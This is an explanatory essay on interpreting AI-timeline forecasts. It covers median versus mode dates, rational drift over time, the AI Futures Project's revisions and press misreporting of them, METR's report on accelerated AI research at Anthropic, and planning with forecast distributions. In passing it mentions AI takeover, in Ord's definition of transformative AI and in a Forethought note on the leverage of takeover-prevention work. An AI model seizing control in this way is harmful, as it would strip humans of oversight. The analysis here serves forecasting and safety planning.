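A single median is still useful because it resists extreme answers, as does the 50% point of an averaged curve. If one of the 1,714 HLMI respondents changed a 50% date from 20 years to a million, the mean of those dates would rise by more than 580 years. But the averaged probability for any given year would change by at most 0.06 percentage points, and the headline year would almost certainly stay the same.

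A median is also useful for comparisons over time if the method stays the same. If a question's wording makes every answer too late by a similar proportion, a fall in the date between rounds still shows that forecasts have moved earlier. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that almost all of its questions are identical to those of 2016 and 2022. The HLMI date fell by more between 2022 and 2023 than question form could explain. The respondents who gave probabilities named later dates, but even they put HLMI 34 years away in 2023, compared with 37 years for both groups combined in 2022.

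However, the comparison needs more than one milestone. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved a year earlier and the date for full automation of labor moved 28 years later. A reader who followed only one of these dates would have concluded that researchers had either hardly changed their minds or become much more sceptical, depending on the date.

The mix of respondents has to stay similar too. In the first three rounds, researchers with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America, so a change in who replies could move the median without anyone changing their mind. The 2023 survey drew on six venues, up from two in the previous survey. Grace and colleagues checked and found that respondents from the new venues held similar opinions to the rest.

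A change of method can produce a much larger jump. Adamczewski says that AI Impacts plans to use his code for later rounds. If it also adopted his combined estimate as the headline, the 2023 result would move from 2047 to 2073 even though no answers had changed. Anyone looking for a trend would then need to recalculate the earlier rounds in the same way.

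## What it means when a forecast date moves or passes

A forecast date can move even when the method stays the same and no other news arrives, because the fact that the event hasn't happened yet is evidence. The forecaster in the running example, whose median wait is 6 years, starts with a 24% chance that the event happens within three years. If three years pass without it and she learns nothing else, she has to drop that 24% and scale up the other 76% to total 100%. Her new median splits the remaining probability in half, which puts it at the 62% quantile of her original distribution, 8.2 years from the start.

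In general, if $F$ is her original cumulative probability and $s$ years have passed without the event, the new median $m_s$ satisfies

$$F(m_s) = \frac{1+F(s)}{2}$$

| Years passed without the event | Median, counted from the start | Remaining wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 8.2 | 5.2 |
| 6 | 11.8 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 16.7 | 6.7 |

A forecaster who said "six years away" and three years later says "five years away" may have made no mistake. If the event still hasn't happened after ten years, she expects to wait longer than she did at the start, because she is probably in one of the slower scenarios she had considered possible all along. The effect depends on how uncertain she was. With a log standard deviation of 0.25 instead of 1, her median after three years would still be 6.0 years from the original forecast, or three more years of waiting, because she had given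 almost no chance to the event happening in the first three years.

The probability that an event happens by a fixed deadline behaves differently from a forecast date. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that an event happens within ten years. If three years pass without it, her probability for the original deadline falls to 60%. If it happens in those three years, her probability rises to 100%. Weighted by their chances of 76% and 24%, the two outcomes average 70%. If she expected her probability to be lower on average next year, she should lower it today.

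*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) turns this principle into a test. If a rational forecaster starts with a probability $p$, the squared changes in that probability through the question's resolution add up to $p(1-p)$ on average, or 0.21 for a start at 70%. Forecasters whose totals are typically much higher than this are overreacting to news. The test needs many questions because the total for any one of them can be far from the average.

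A median date, by contrast, can drift. As long as the event hasn't happened, each revision tends to move the date later. So a date that stays put or moves earlier usually reflects news of faster progress than the forecaster had expected.

### How little a missed year proves

Suppose one forecaster gives a 27% chance that an event happens by a certain date and another gives 5%. If the date passes without the event, that outcome had a 73% chance according to the first forecaster and 95% according to the second, so it favours the second by only 1.3 to 1. A reader who found them equally credible beforehand should now put 57% probability on the second being right. If the event had happened, the outcome would have favoured the first by 5.4 to 1, and the same reader should have put 84% on the first.

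A single missed date is strong evidence against a forecaster only if they were confident the event would happen by then. If one forecaster gave it a 90% chance and another gave it 5%, the miss favours the second by 9.5 to 1. Misses on less confident forecasts add up if the forecaster keeps renewing the claim. If one forecaster gives the event a 27% chance every January for the coming year and a rival gives it 5%, the evidence favours the rival by 3.7 to 1 after five years without the event and by 14 to 1 after ten.

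In January 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 27% chance that AI would match top human experts by 2028, the most likely year in his distribution. If 2028 ends without such AI, many people will say he was wrong, although he gave that outcome a 73% chance.

### What the authors of AI 2027 expected

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI that automates coding during 2027, then speeds up AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. In *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one of the authors says this timeline was faster than their medians but close to most of their modes, which were around 2027 or 2028.

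Another participant objected to the word "mode". He had heard the authors describe a different method, in which they asked at each point of the story what would most likely happen next and continued from there. A story written this way finishes too early. In the earlier example of a project with two stages, each with a median of 3 years, the most likely length of each stage is 1.1 years, so a story that always takes the most likely next step finishes in 2.2 years. But the most likely total is about 4.2 years, and the median total is 7.3. The author replied that he had meant the most likely year of arrival. This clarifies what the forecast meant, but the objection could still apply to how the group wrote the story.

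For the medians, AI Futures Project has compiled a history that goes back to 2018. The milestone is AGI, which the group now takes to mean AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It also calls this top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI. Kokotajlo's medians were:

| Date of forecast | Median year | Approximate wait (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | 52 |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | 30 |
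| November 2020 | 2030 | 10 |
| August 2021 | 2029 | 8 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | 4.6 |
| January 2025 | 2027 | 2.5 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 3.2 |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 | 4.4 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 4.6 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | 4.9 |

The first two rows are reconstructions. In 2018, Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and Lifland read that as a median of perhaps 2070. The November 2020 forecast was for a "point of no return", not AGI itself.

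Kokotajlo's date stayed at 2027 for two years. If he had learned nothing in that time, and his uncertainty had roughly the shape of the running example, the passage of time alone would have moved it to about the end of 2028. Staying at 2027 therefore meant that AI was progressing faster than he had expected. Between April 2025 and January 2026, his median slipped by about two and a half years, and the passage of time accounts for only about four months of that. The rest was a change of mind. In November 2025 he wrote that events seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario.

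Lifland's own median date for AGI fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 by April 2025, with intermediate estimates of 2050, 2038, 2035 and 2032. Over the same period, his probability of AGI by 2036 rose from a little over 10% to more than half. Five revisions in the same direction suggest that he reacted too weakly to each piece of news, though one series of forecasts on one question is weak evidence. Lifland recalls that in 2021 he was adjusting for the fact that people in AI tend to be selected for short timelines. The adjustment was sensible in principle, but it probably kept his date too late for some years.

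At publication, the lead author's median forecast was slightly later than 2027, and Lifland's was about four years later than 2027. Neither had told readers this very prominently.

### How newspapers found a delay

At the end of December 2025 the group released a new model of AI timelines, with a website that displayed a date for each milestone. Several newspapers reported that the group had postponed its forecast. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* correctly described 2027 as the year the group had thought most likely for automated coding, then reported "about a three-year delay", with superintelligence in 2034. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian retelling of a Guardian article, reported that automated coding had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s. The Japanese technology editor 一色 (Isshiki), in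 *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, gave May 2031 for automated coding and July 2034 for superintelligence, and called this a delay of about four years.

In reply, AI Futures Project distinguished between the most likely year for a milestone, the median arrival date, and the date its model gives when every parameter is set to its median. The old figure of 2027 was a most likely year, while the new figures on the website were model outputs with median parameters, so the difference between them doesn't measure a change in anyone's belief.

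The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror also presented the website's results as Kokotajlo's view, although the website used Lifland's settings by default. In addition, the Washington Post compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's own new median.

The group's published figures allow some fairer comparisons:

| What is compared | April 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
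| Old mode with new median-parameter output, automated coding | 2027 | May 2031 | about 4 years later |
| Lifland's median, automated coding | 2030 | early 2032 | less than 2 years later |
| Kokotajlo's median, AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | about 2.5 years later |
| Lifland's median, AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | about 3.5 years later |
| Most likely year, AGI | 2027 or 2028 | 2028 | at most 1 year later |

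(The second row is not perfect either, because the group changed its coding milestone slightly between the two dates. The last sets what most of the authors thought in 2025 beside Kokotajlo's distribution alone.)

The Independent's figure of three years was, by luck, close to the real change in the two men's medians for AGI. Readers of these articles would still have got the starting point wrong, believing that the two men had expected AGI in 2027 and then lost confidence. The peak of Kokotajlo's distribution hardly moved. Depending on the statistic, the same revision can accurately be described as a delay of one year or of two and a half years.

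The *AI 2027* team accepts part of the blame for the confusion. It points out that *AI 2027* stressed its uncertainty several times. But the title names a year, and most people who hear of a forecast never reach its caveats. Isshiki writes that he first read the scenario as close to fortune-telling because it named a specific year. The team concedes that its old and new figures were tricky to compare correctly because it had not prominently reported the old medians or the new mode. It has added a paragraph on uncertainty to the foreword and made Kokotajlo's settings the website's default. A commenter under the team's reply suggested a fixed vocabulary in which each word, such as "likely", stands for a stated range of probabilities.

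### Earlier again in April and August 2026

Within three months the dates had started moving the other way. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave new medians for the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier, putting Kokotajlo's around mid-2029.

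Kokotajlo's forecast moved partly because of new data. METR had revised its method and evaluated several new systems, and the trend since 2024 had continued at its fast pace. He cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also changed a judgement about what an Automated Coder would need to do. He had assumed it would need to manage three-year tasks at 80% success, but lowered this to one year after seeing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. At a steady doubling time of four months, that change alone makes the forecast about six months earlier. A reader who sees only the new date can't tell how much of the shift came from measurements and how much from changing the requirement.

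In August, Lifland and colleagues described their timelines as only slightly shorter. They also published three quantiles for each author's Automated Coder forecast:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

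The early ends are five months apart and the late ends are 40 years apart. All the dates assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, a condition the group made explicit in this update.

The August update relied less on METR's trend. Its preferred method starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. If $u$ is the uplift now, $U$ the uplift of an Automated Coder and $D$ the doubling time of $u-1$, the milestone arrives after

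$$D \times \log_2\frac{U-1}{u-1}$$

Kokotajlo's medians were $u=2$, $U=20$ and $D=5$ months, which gives 21 months, or May 2028. But present uplift is hard to measure. A METR study found a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees, surveyed in April, estimated an uplift of about 4. The same formula gives spring 2030 if present uplift is 1.04 and autumn 2027 if it is 4.

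Methods based on METR's trend, coding uplift and company revenue all gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. Lifland and colleagues took this agreement as a somewhat encouraging sign that their forecasts were robust, but less than three months later they no longer found it reassuring.

### METR's report on Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They studied internal data, including benchmark results for unreleased AI models, and interviewed staff.

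They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a post on a little-known blog, lists several of the estimates:

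| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two reasons METR gave why the figures might be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look faster by comparison. METR also saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several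 times during the work and was not confident.

In informal Slack polls, employees said the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR's researchers had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would help other developers go faster. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development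 amid slowdown calls* adds that METR's own team disagreed on some points.

### "2027 After All"

Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded with *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, whose full title continues "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The claims in the text are more careful. All the authors think a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will likely arrive in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. SAR is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The authors' individual probabilities for TED-AI arriving before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

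"Will" in the title thus corresponds to "likely" for one milestone and to something near an even chance for the other. The title also omits the condition about a slowdown, which is far from a formality. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. The update itself urges a pause. Suppose a reader accepts a 60% chance of SAR in 2027 without a slowdown, and sees a 30% chance of a slowdown that would push it past 2027. The unconditional chance is then

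$$0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.42$$

and "likely" has become "less likely than not", without any disagreement about the technology.

"After all" is also misleading because it suggests a return to what the group believed when it published *AI 2027*. At that time, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was 2028, and Lifland didn't expect even automated coding before 2030. By November 2026, the authors all considered SAR more likely than not in 2027, which was a stronger claim about that year than they had made in *AI 2027*.

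The group had complained in January about newspapers that made it sound confident of 2027. In November, Kokotajlo's own summary on social media said that the explosion seemed to be coming in 2027, and it gave no probability or condition for journalists to leave out. Mother Jones opened its article with that summary. An alarming title may well be the right choice for people who want a pause within months, but critics will quote it if 2027 passes without an explosion.

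### How the dates moved so far in three months

In August Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of SAR before 2029. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes Lifland as saying that his median had moved from about 2030 to 2027. The biggest reason for the change was METR's report. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, which is roughly the result of crediting AI with 80% of a doubling. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive, their own model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

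They then estimated a new date in several ways:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extending the software-research speedup gained per point of the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |
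| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

The straight-line estimate is the most persuasive because it doesn't assume that AI research speeds up any further. The last row deserves the least weight because it comes from running the model many times and discarding every run that doesn't match METR's estimate. If fewer than 4% of runs match, fewer than 400 out of 10,000 are left, and those have the most extreme settings. When the group also required a speedup of 1.2 times in May 2026, the date moved later again.

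Such a surprise also raises the question of whether to keep using the model. Suppose a reader was 90% sure the model was about right, and thought some rival view would have given the observed speedup a 40% chance. After seeing the speedup, the reader should be only 47% sure of the model. The group looked for what had gone wrong but could not reach strong conclusions. It also warned that the post was rushed and might contain modelling errors, though it thought these very unlikely to undermine the main result.

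Agreement among the methods is limited evidence that their dates are right. Most of them depend on METR's report or on figures from Anthropic, so an error in either source would shift several dates together. For example, METR would not have been surprised by an overall speedup of only 1.3 times. Crediting AI with 80% of that gain would give a factor of 1.24 instead of 1.7.

### The case that the November update overreacts

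The economist Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, had at first largely endorsed METR's findings and later changed his mind about what they imply. His first objection concerns the milestones. METR measured progress towards automating AI research. People with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from an AI that excels at research on AI to one that matches experts in everything else, because that may require data that is slow to collect. METR's report contains no evidence on that step, so it gives those people little reason to move their date for TED-AI. (Tadepalli quotes the range of 35 to 65% accurately and then shortens it to a prediction of superintelligence in 2027, which shows how easily this happens even to careful readers.)

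He also doubts that AI caused most of the faster progress. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training but not for experiments, and a company whose researchers become more productive has strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments. In a model he borrows from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, doubling that computing power relative to its trend would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24.

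In his third argument, he checks the employees' claims against their implications. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI. When OpenAI asked its own staff a similar question, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount or 30% of its computing power to keep the current AI instead of going back to an older model. Under the same assumptions, those answers imply that AI makes researchers about 1.3 times as fast, which would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

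Multiplying his two factors gives about 1.4, which is well below METR's central estimate of 2 but within the range that METR would not find surprising, and equal to the estimate for all developers together. Tadepalli has therefore shown that a much smaller role for AI fits the public evidence about as well, but not that the acceleration is an illusion. Lifland and colleagues can reply that their straight-line estimate requires only that the recent pace continue, whatever its cause. This is a good reply for SAR, provided that the extra computing power also keeps growing, but it doesn't help with the step to TED-AI.

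Another criticism is that the forecasters should have revised their forecasts earlier. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi argues that anyone who made a major revision because of METR's report must have been mistaken before. This is wrong as a general rule, because a rational forecaster who gives something a 4% chance will make a large revision one time in 25. But Zvi's complaint has a firmer basis in this case. Anthropic had already published an estimate of at least 1.5 times in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks earlier. Forecasters could have read that estimate in September, so METR's report should have moved them in November only to the extent that they trust METR more than Anthropic.

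Zvi puts the probability of SAR in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. His disagreement with the group is smaller than it sounds. If he means 45% and they mean 55%, a 2027 without SAR would favour his forecast over theirs by only 1.2 to 1.

If 2027 passes without TED-AI, we would learn more about the group's forecast for it. Non-arrival would favour a sceptic who gives 5% over the author who gives 35% by 1.5 to 1, and over the one who gives 65% by 2.7 to 1. Arrival would favour those two authors over the sceptic by 7 to 1 and 13 to 1, respectively. If governments or companies impose a serious slowdown, the condition fails and the outcome tests neither side's forecast.

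### How to compare two dates

Before subtracting one forecast date from another, a reader should check that four things match:

1. **The milestone.** In August, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027. In November, he thought SAR likely in 2027. Anyone who follows only the year sees no change, yet SAR is the harder milestone and his date for it had moved at least a year earlier.
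2. **The statistic.** A mode can be compared with a mode and a median with a median. If the earlier forecast gave only a most likely year, it is better to ask for the new most likely year than to use whatever number the forecaster now displays.
3. **The conditions.** A forecast that assumes maximum speed will normally give an earlier date than one that allows for pauses, regulation and war. When a forecaster adds or removes such an assumption, the date moves although the forecaster's view of the technology may not have.
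4. **The source.** A person's final belief should be compared with the same person's earlier belief, and a model's output with the output of the same model. The two can be more than a year apart, as Lifland's were in January 2026.

If all four match, the reader can subtract the drift that comes from waiting and treat the rest of the change as a response to news. Lifland moved his date for SAR from about 2030 to 2027, and all four match as far as his short statement shows. Three months of waiting would have pushed his date slightly later, so new evidence or new judgement moved it earlier by slightly more than the full three years. When one of the four doesn't match and the forecaster hasn't published the missing figure, the reader can still quote both dates with their descriptions, but should not call the difference a delay.

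## Planning and communicating with one number

Most plans need a single number, even when the forecast behind them is a distribution. A charity signs a lease for a fixed number of years, and a ministry has to choose the month its new unit starts work. A point forecast is enough if every plausible outcome leads to the same choice. For example, a household should buy a smoke alarm whether its next fire is two years away or forty.

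A single number is also enough when costs rise linearly with the outcome. Suppose a charity pays a researcher $100,000 a year until the event in the running example happens. Its expected bill is $100,000 times the mean wait of 9.9 years, or $990,000, whatever the shape of the distribution. But the charity needs the mean. If it has only seen the median of 6 years in a headline, it will budget $600,000, which is $390,000 less than the expected bill.

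### When the average input gives the wrong answer

Planning with the average wait for an event can make an option look worse than it is. Suppose an event is equally likely to happen after 2 years or after 14, an average of 8, and someone is considering a five-year training course that will be useful only until the event. If the wait were exactly 8 years, the course would give 3 years of use. But it will actually give either 0 or 9 years of use, an average of 4.5.

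The error can also go the other way. Suppose a charity has enough money to work for 8 years, but its work ends if the event happens first. If the event took exactly 8 years to happen, the charity would do 8 years of work. In reality it will do either 2 years or 8, an average of 5.

Jensen's inequality is the general rule. If the graph of a function $g$ bends upwards, as it does for the course, then

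$$E[g(X)] \ge g(E[X])$$

so the average outcome is at least as high as the outcome at the average input. If the graph bends downwards, as it does for the charity, the inequality is reversed. The two sides are always equal only when the graph is a straight line.

In the running example, the answer depends heavily on which number the planner uses:

| How the planner treats the wait | Expected use of a five-year course |
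|---|---|
| As exactly 6 years (median) | 1.0 year |
| As exactly 9.9 years (mean) | 4.9 years |
| As the full distribution | 5.9 years |

Someone who plans with the median will probably reject a course that gives almost six years of use on average. The average can also mislead, because it comes largely from the long waits. There is a 43% chance that the event happens before the course ends and the student gets no use from it.

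### The best date to be ready

Many plans come down to choosing a date by which to be ready. Suppose that being late costs $a$ for each year between the event and the end of the preparations, and being early costs $b$ for each year the finished preparations sit unused. These costs work like the quantile score, with $b$ as the charge for each year the event comes after the chosen date $x$ and $a$ as the charge for each year it comes before. By the same argument, the expected cost is lowest when

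$$F(x) = \frac{b}{a+b}$$

So the best date is a quantile of the distribution, and the two costs determine which one. If they are equal, it is the median. If lateness is nine times as costly as earliness, it is the 10% quantile, which is 1.7 years in the running example. With $a=9$ and $b=1$, the expected costs are:

| Date to be ready | Chance of being late | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 years (10% quantile) | 10% | 8.8 |
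| 6.0 years (median) | 50% | 18.2 |
| 9.9 years (mean) | 69% | 37.9 |

Planning for the median costs twice as much as planning for the best date. If lateness were only three times as costly as earliness, the best date would be 3.1 years, and if earliness were nine times as costly as lateness, it would be 21.6 years. Retailers use the same rule for stock. A shop that loses $30 on each coat it could have sold but didn't stock, and $10 on each one left over, should order the 75% quantile of demand.

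The rule assumes that losses grow steadily with each year of error. That doesn't fit an evacuation plan, because if a volcano erupts before the plan is ready, it hardly matters whether the plan was one month late or ten years late. If being late at all causes a fixed loss $L$, the planner should be ready when the yearly risk of the event, given that it hasn't happened yet, first reaches $b/L$ (provided that preparing is worth the cost at all). If $L$ is 20 times $b$, the yearly cost of being early, this threshold is one in twenty. The yearly risk in the running example reaches it after about seven months, although the forecaster gives only about a 1% chance that the event will have happened by then. This date depends on the earliest part of her distribution, which is probably the part she knows least about.

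A single number can therefore be exactly right for one plan and badly wrong for another based on the same belief. A forecaster who publishes for the general public doesn't know how bad an overestimate or an underestimate would be for each reader, so she can't choose the right quantile for them.

### Planning for several dates at once

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that people planning for advanced AI should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. He forecasts transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He thinks a spread this wide is the right response to lasting disagreement among well-informed people, many of whom have wide distributions themselves.

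To show what this means for a planner, he divides Kokotajlo's distribution by US presidential term:

| Arrival of AI at the level of top experts | Probability |
|---|---|
| Present term | 28% |
| Next term | 35% |
| The term after that | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

Someone who prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one. Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast earlier, so the percentages are out of date, but the problem is the same. If AI arrives by 2028, the president, the leading companies and the main techniques will probably be the same as now. Ord thinks that by 2035 there may be different leading companies, a strong Chinese chip industry and high unemployment, and the public may want AI regulation that no politician would propose today.

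Ord warns officials not to respond to this uncertainty by picking whichever credible date is most convenient. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He also warns against waiting for the experts to agree, which will probably happen only when it is too late for anything but crude measures.

Instead, he recommends a portfolio, in which some people prepare for early arrival while others work on projects that take a decade to produce results. The case for a portfolio depends on diminishing returns. Suppose a funder divides $100 million among the four periods, and each doubling of the money spent on a period adds the same benefit if AI arrives then. The funder should then divide the money in proportion to the probabilities, with $28 million for the present term and $35 million for the next. If every extra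 dollar did as much good as the last, the funder should put everything into one period. Diminishing returns are plausible for a whole field but much less so for one person, who can hardly devote 13% of a career to each of several plans.

A distribution can also show that a slow project is worth doing when a single date would rule it out. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, and he gives a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives sooner, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. In the running example, a five-year project would keep 57%. Someone who planned with the mode of 2.2 years would give it no value, and someone who planned with the median of 6 years would see no loss. Ord guesses that when a person's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI.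 He cites Giving What We Can, a charitable pledge organisation he co-founded in 2009, which now has more than 10,000 members.

He thinks governments do far too little to prepare for early arrival, while people who already work on AI risk may prepare for it too much and neglect slower projects. He isn't sure about the second point, because it is hard to know everything those people are working on.

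Ord also worries that when a named year passes without the predicted event, people may dismiss the forecaster and their wider community. He thinks most people treat the year as the date from which they can start complaining, though academics may hope they will read it as a median. He expects some of this reaction in 2027. A reader who has heard only the year can't tell how little such a miss proves.

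### Whether short timelines should count for more

Many people accept a broad distribution but think planners should give extra weight to early arrival dates, because their work has more leverage there, meaning that a given effort would improve the outcome more if AI arrived then. If AI arrives soon, few people will have worked on its dangers, so each person's work matters more. They can also aim their work better, since they already know which companies, governments and techniques are likely to be involved.

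A post in the newsletter Multiplier applies these arguments, which it takes from Greenblatt, to someone who could spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make each later year of work 40% more effective until the end of 2036. If the student plans with a single date for transformative AI, the end of 2033, the two options are equal, because five years of work after the degree, counted at 1.4 each, equal seven years of ordinary work without it.

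The post then replaces the single date with a distribution. It asks when people will make the most important decisions about AI, which could be before or after the technology arrives, and multiplies each period's share by a rough estimate of leverage:

| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
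| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Without leverage, the degree wins narrowly. Starting work at once reaches 60 points' worth of decisions by 2036, while the degree reaches 45 points that count 1.4 each, or 63. With leverage, the 15 points before 2029 count triple, so starting at once scores 90 and the degree still scores 63. The post says its leverage figures may be totally wrong. But given the other assumptions, the degree loses whenever leverage before 2029 is more than 1.2 times its level in the following eight years, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure of 3.

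This argument depends on leverage being higher in the near term, which Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) disputes as a general rule. More time lets people who work on AI risk raise money, train researchers and understand the problem better. The note suggests that work to stop AI from taking over has the most leverage if AI research is fully automated in 2 to 10 years. Researchers are best placed at the short end of that range and funders at the long end. It also suggests that work to improve a future in which humans keep control has the most leverage if automation is more than 10 years away.

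The note also estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be worth 30 to 50% more if automation came by 2035 than if it came by 2027, mainly because a slower transition makes an extreme concentration of power less likely. Reducing the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as reducing it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. The estimates are rough by the note's own account, and such estimates are largely guesswork. But the note shows that leverage depends on the kind of work as well as the date.

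None of this justifies planning with a single date. In the post, 56% of the weighted distribution still falls after 2028, and the answer depends on all four periods. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, comes closest to recommending a single date when he suggests that people focus on "30th percentile timelines". He calls this very simplistic and says that in theory they should weigh the effects of their actions across all timelines. His suggestion would make sense for choosing one date to be ready by, because the 30% quantile is the best choice when being late is about 2.3 times as bad as being early by the same amount, but it would be a poor way to divide a budget.

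Delaney also recommends that people specialise. Someone already working at a leading AI company should concentrate on very short timelines, and someone still at school on longer ones, even if both have the same beliefs about when AI will arrive. So a person who says "I'm planning for 2028" may not expect AI in 2028. In the post's figures, the weighting moves the median from about the end of 2034 to early 2030. Publishing the second date as a forecast would mislead readers by almost five years.

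### Manski on incredible certitude

Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for exact predictions that analysts make without the evidence to support them. One of his main examples is the Congressional Budget Office, which by convention gives Congress a single figure for how a proposed law would change the federal deficit over ten years. The effect depends on the economy and on how people respond to the law, and no one can predict either that precisely.

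He also describes "dueling certitudes", in which experts make contradictory predictions and each leaves out the uncertainty. AI timelines have this problem when one expert predicts human-level AI by 2027 and another rules it out for decades. Readers can only choose a side, although the experts' full distributions might overlap substantially.

He objects mainly that officials who believe a single figure have no reason to hedge, spread their money across several policies, or pay for research that would narrow the uncertainty. This fits the readiness date calculation, in which an official with only the median would pay twice the necessary cost.

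The convention's one real advantage is that when both parties accept the same official figure, they can argue about a law's merits without each producing its own estimate. But the budget office could keep that advantage by publishing the same figure with a range around it. The remaining defence of giving a number without a range is that people dislike uncertainty or lose trust in anyone who admits it, and psychologists have tested this directly.

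### Do ranges cost a forecaster trust?

The older evidence partly supports people who defend giving a single number. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), Yaniv and Foster ran three studies in which people ranked estimates by preference. One question gave two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, "140 to 150" and "50 to 300". Participants knew the correct answer was 159, which only the wide range contained, yet 90% preferred the narrow one. Yaniv and Foster explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness.

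The preference can be reasonable. Under the Winkler score for 80% intervals, the narrow range's penalty is its width of 10 plus ten times its miss of 9, or 100 in total, while the wide range's penalty is 250. If the two had been 95% intervals, the miss would have been multiplied by 40, and the wide range would have had the lower penalty, 250 against 370. But people who care this much about informativeness pressure forecasters to state ranges that are too narrow. A forecaster who honestly says "between 1.7 and 21.6 years" may seem less helpful than a colleague who says "5 to 7".

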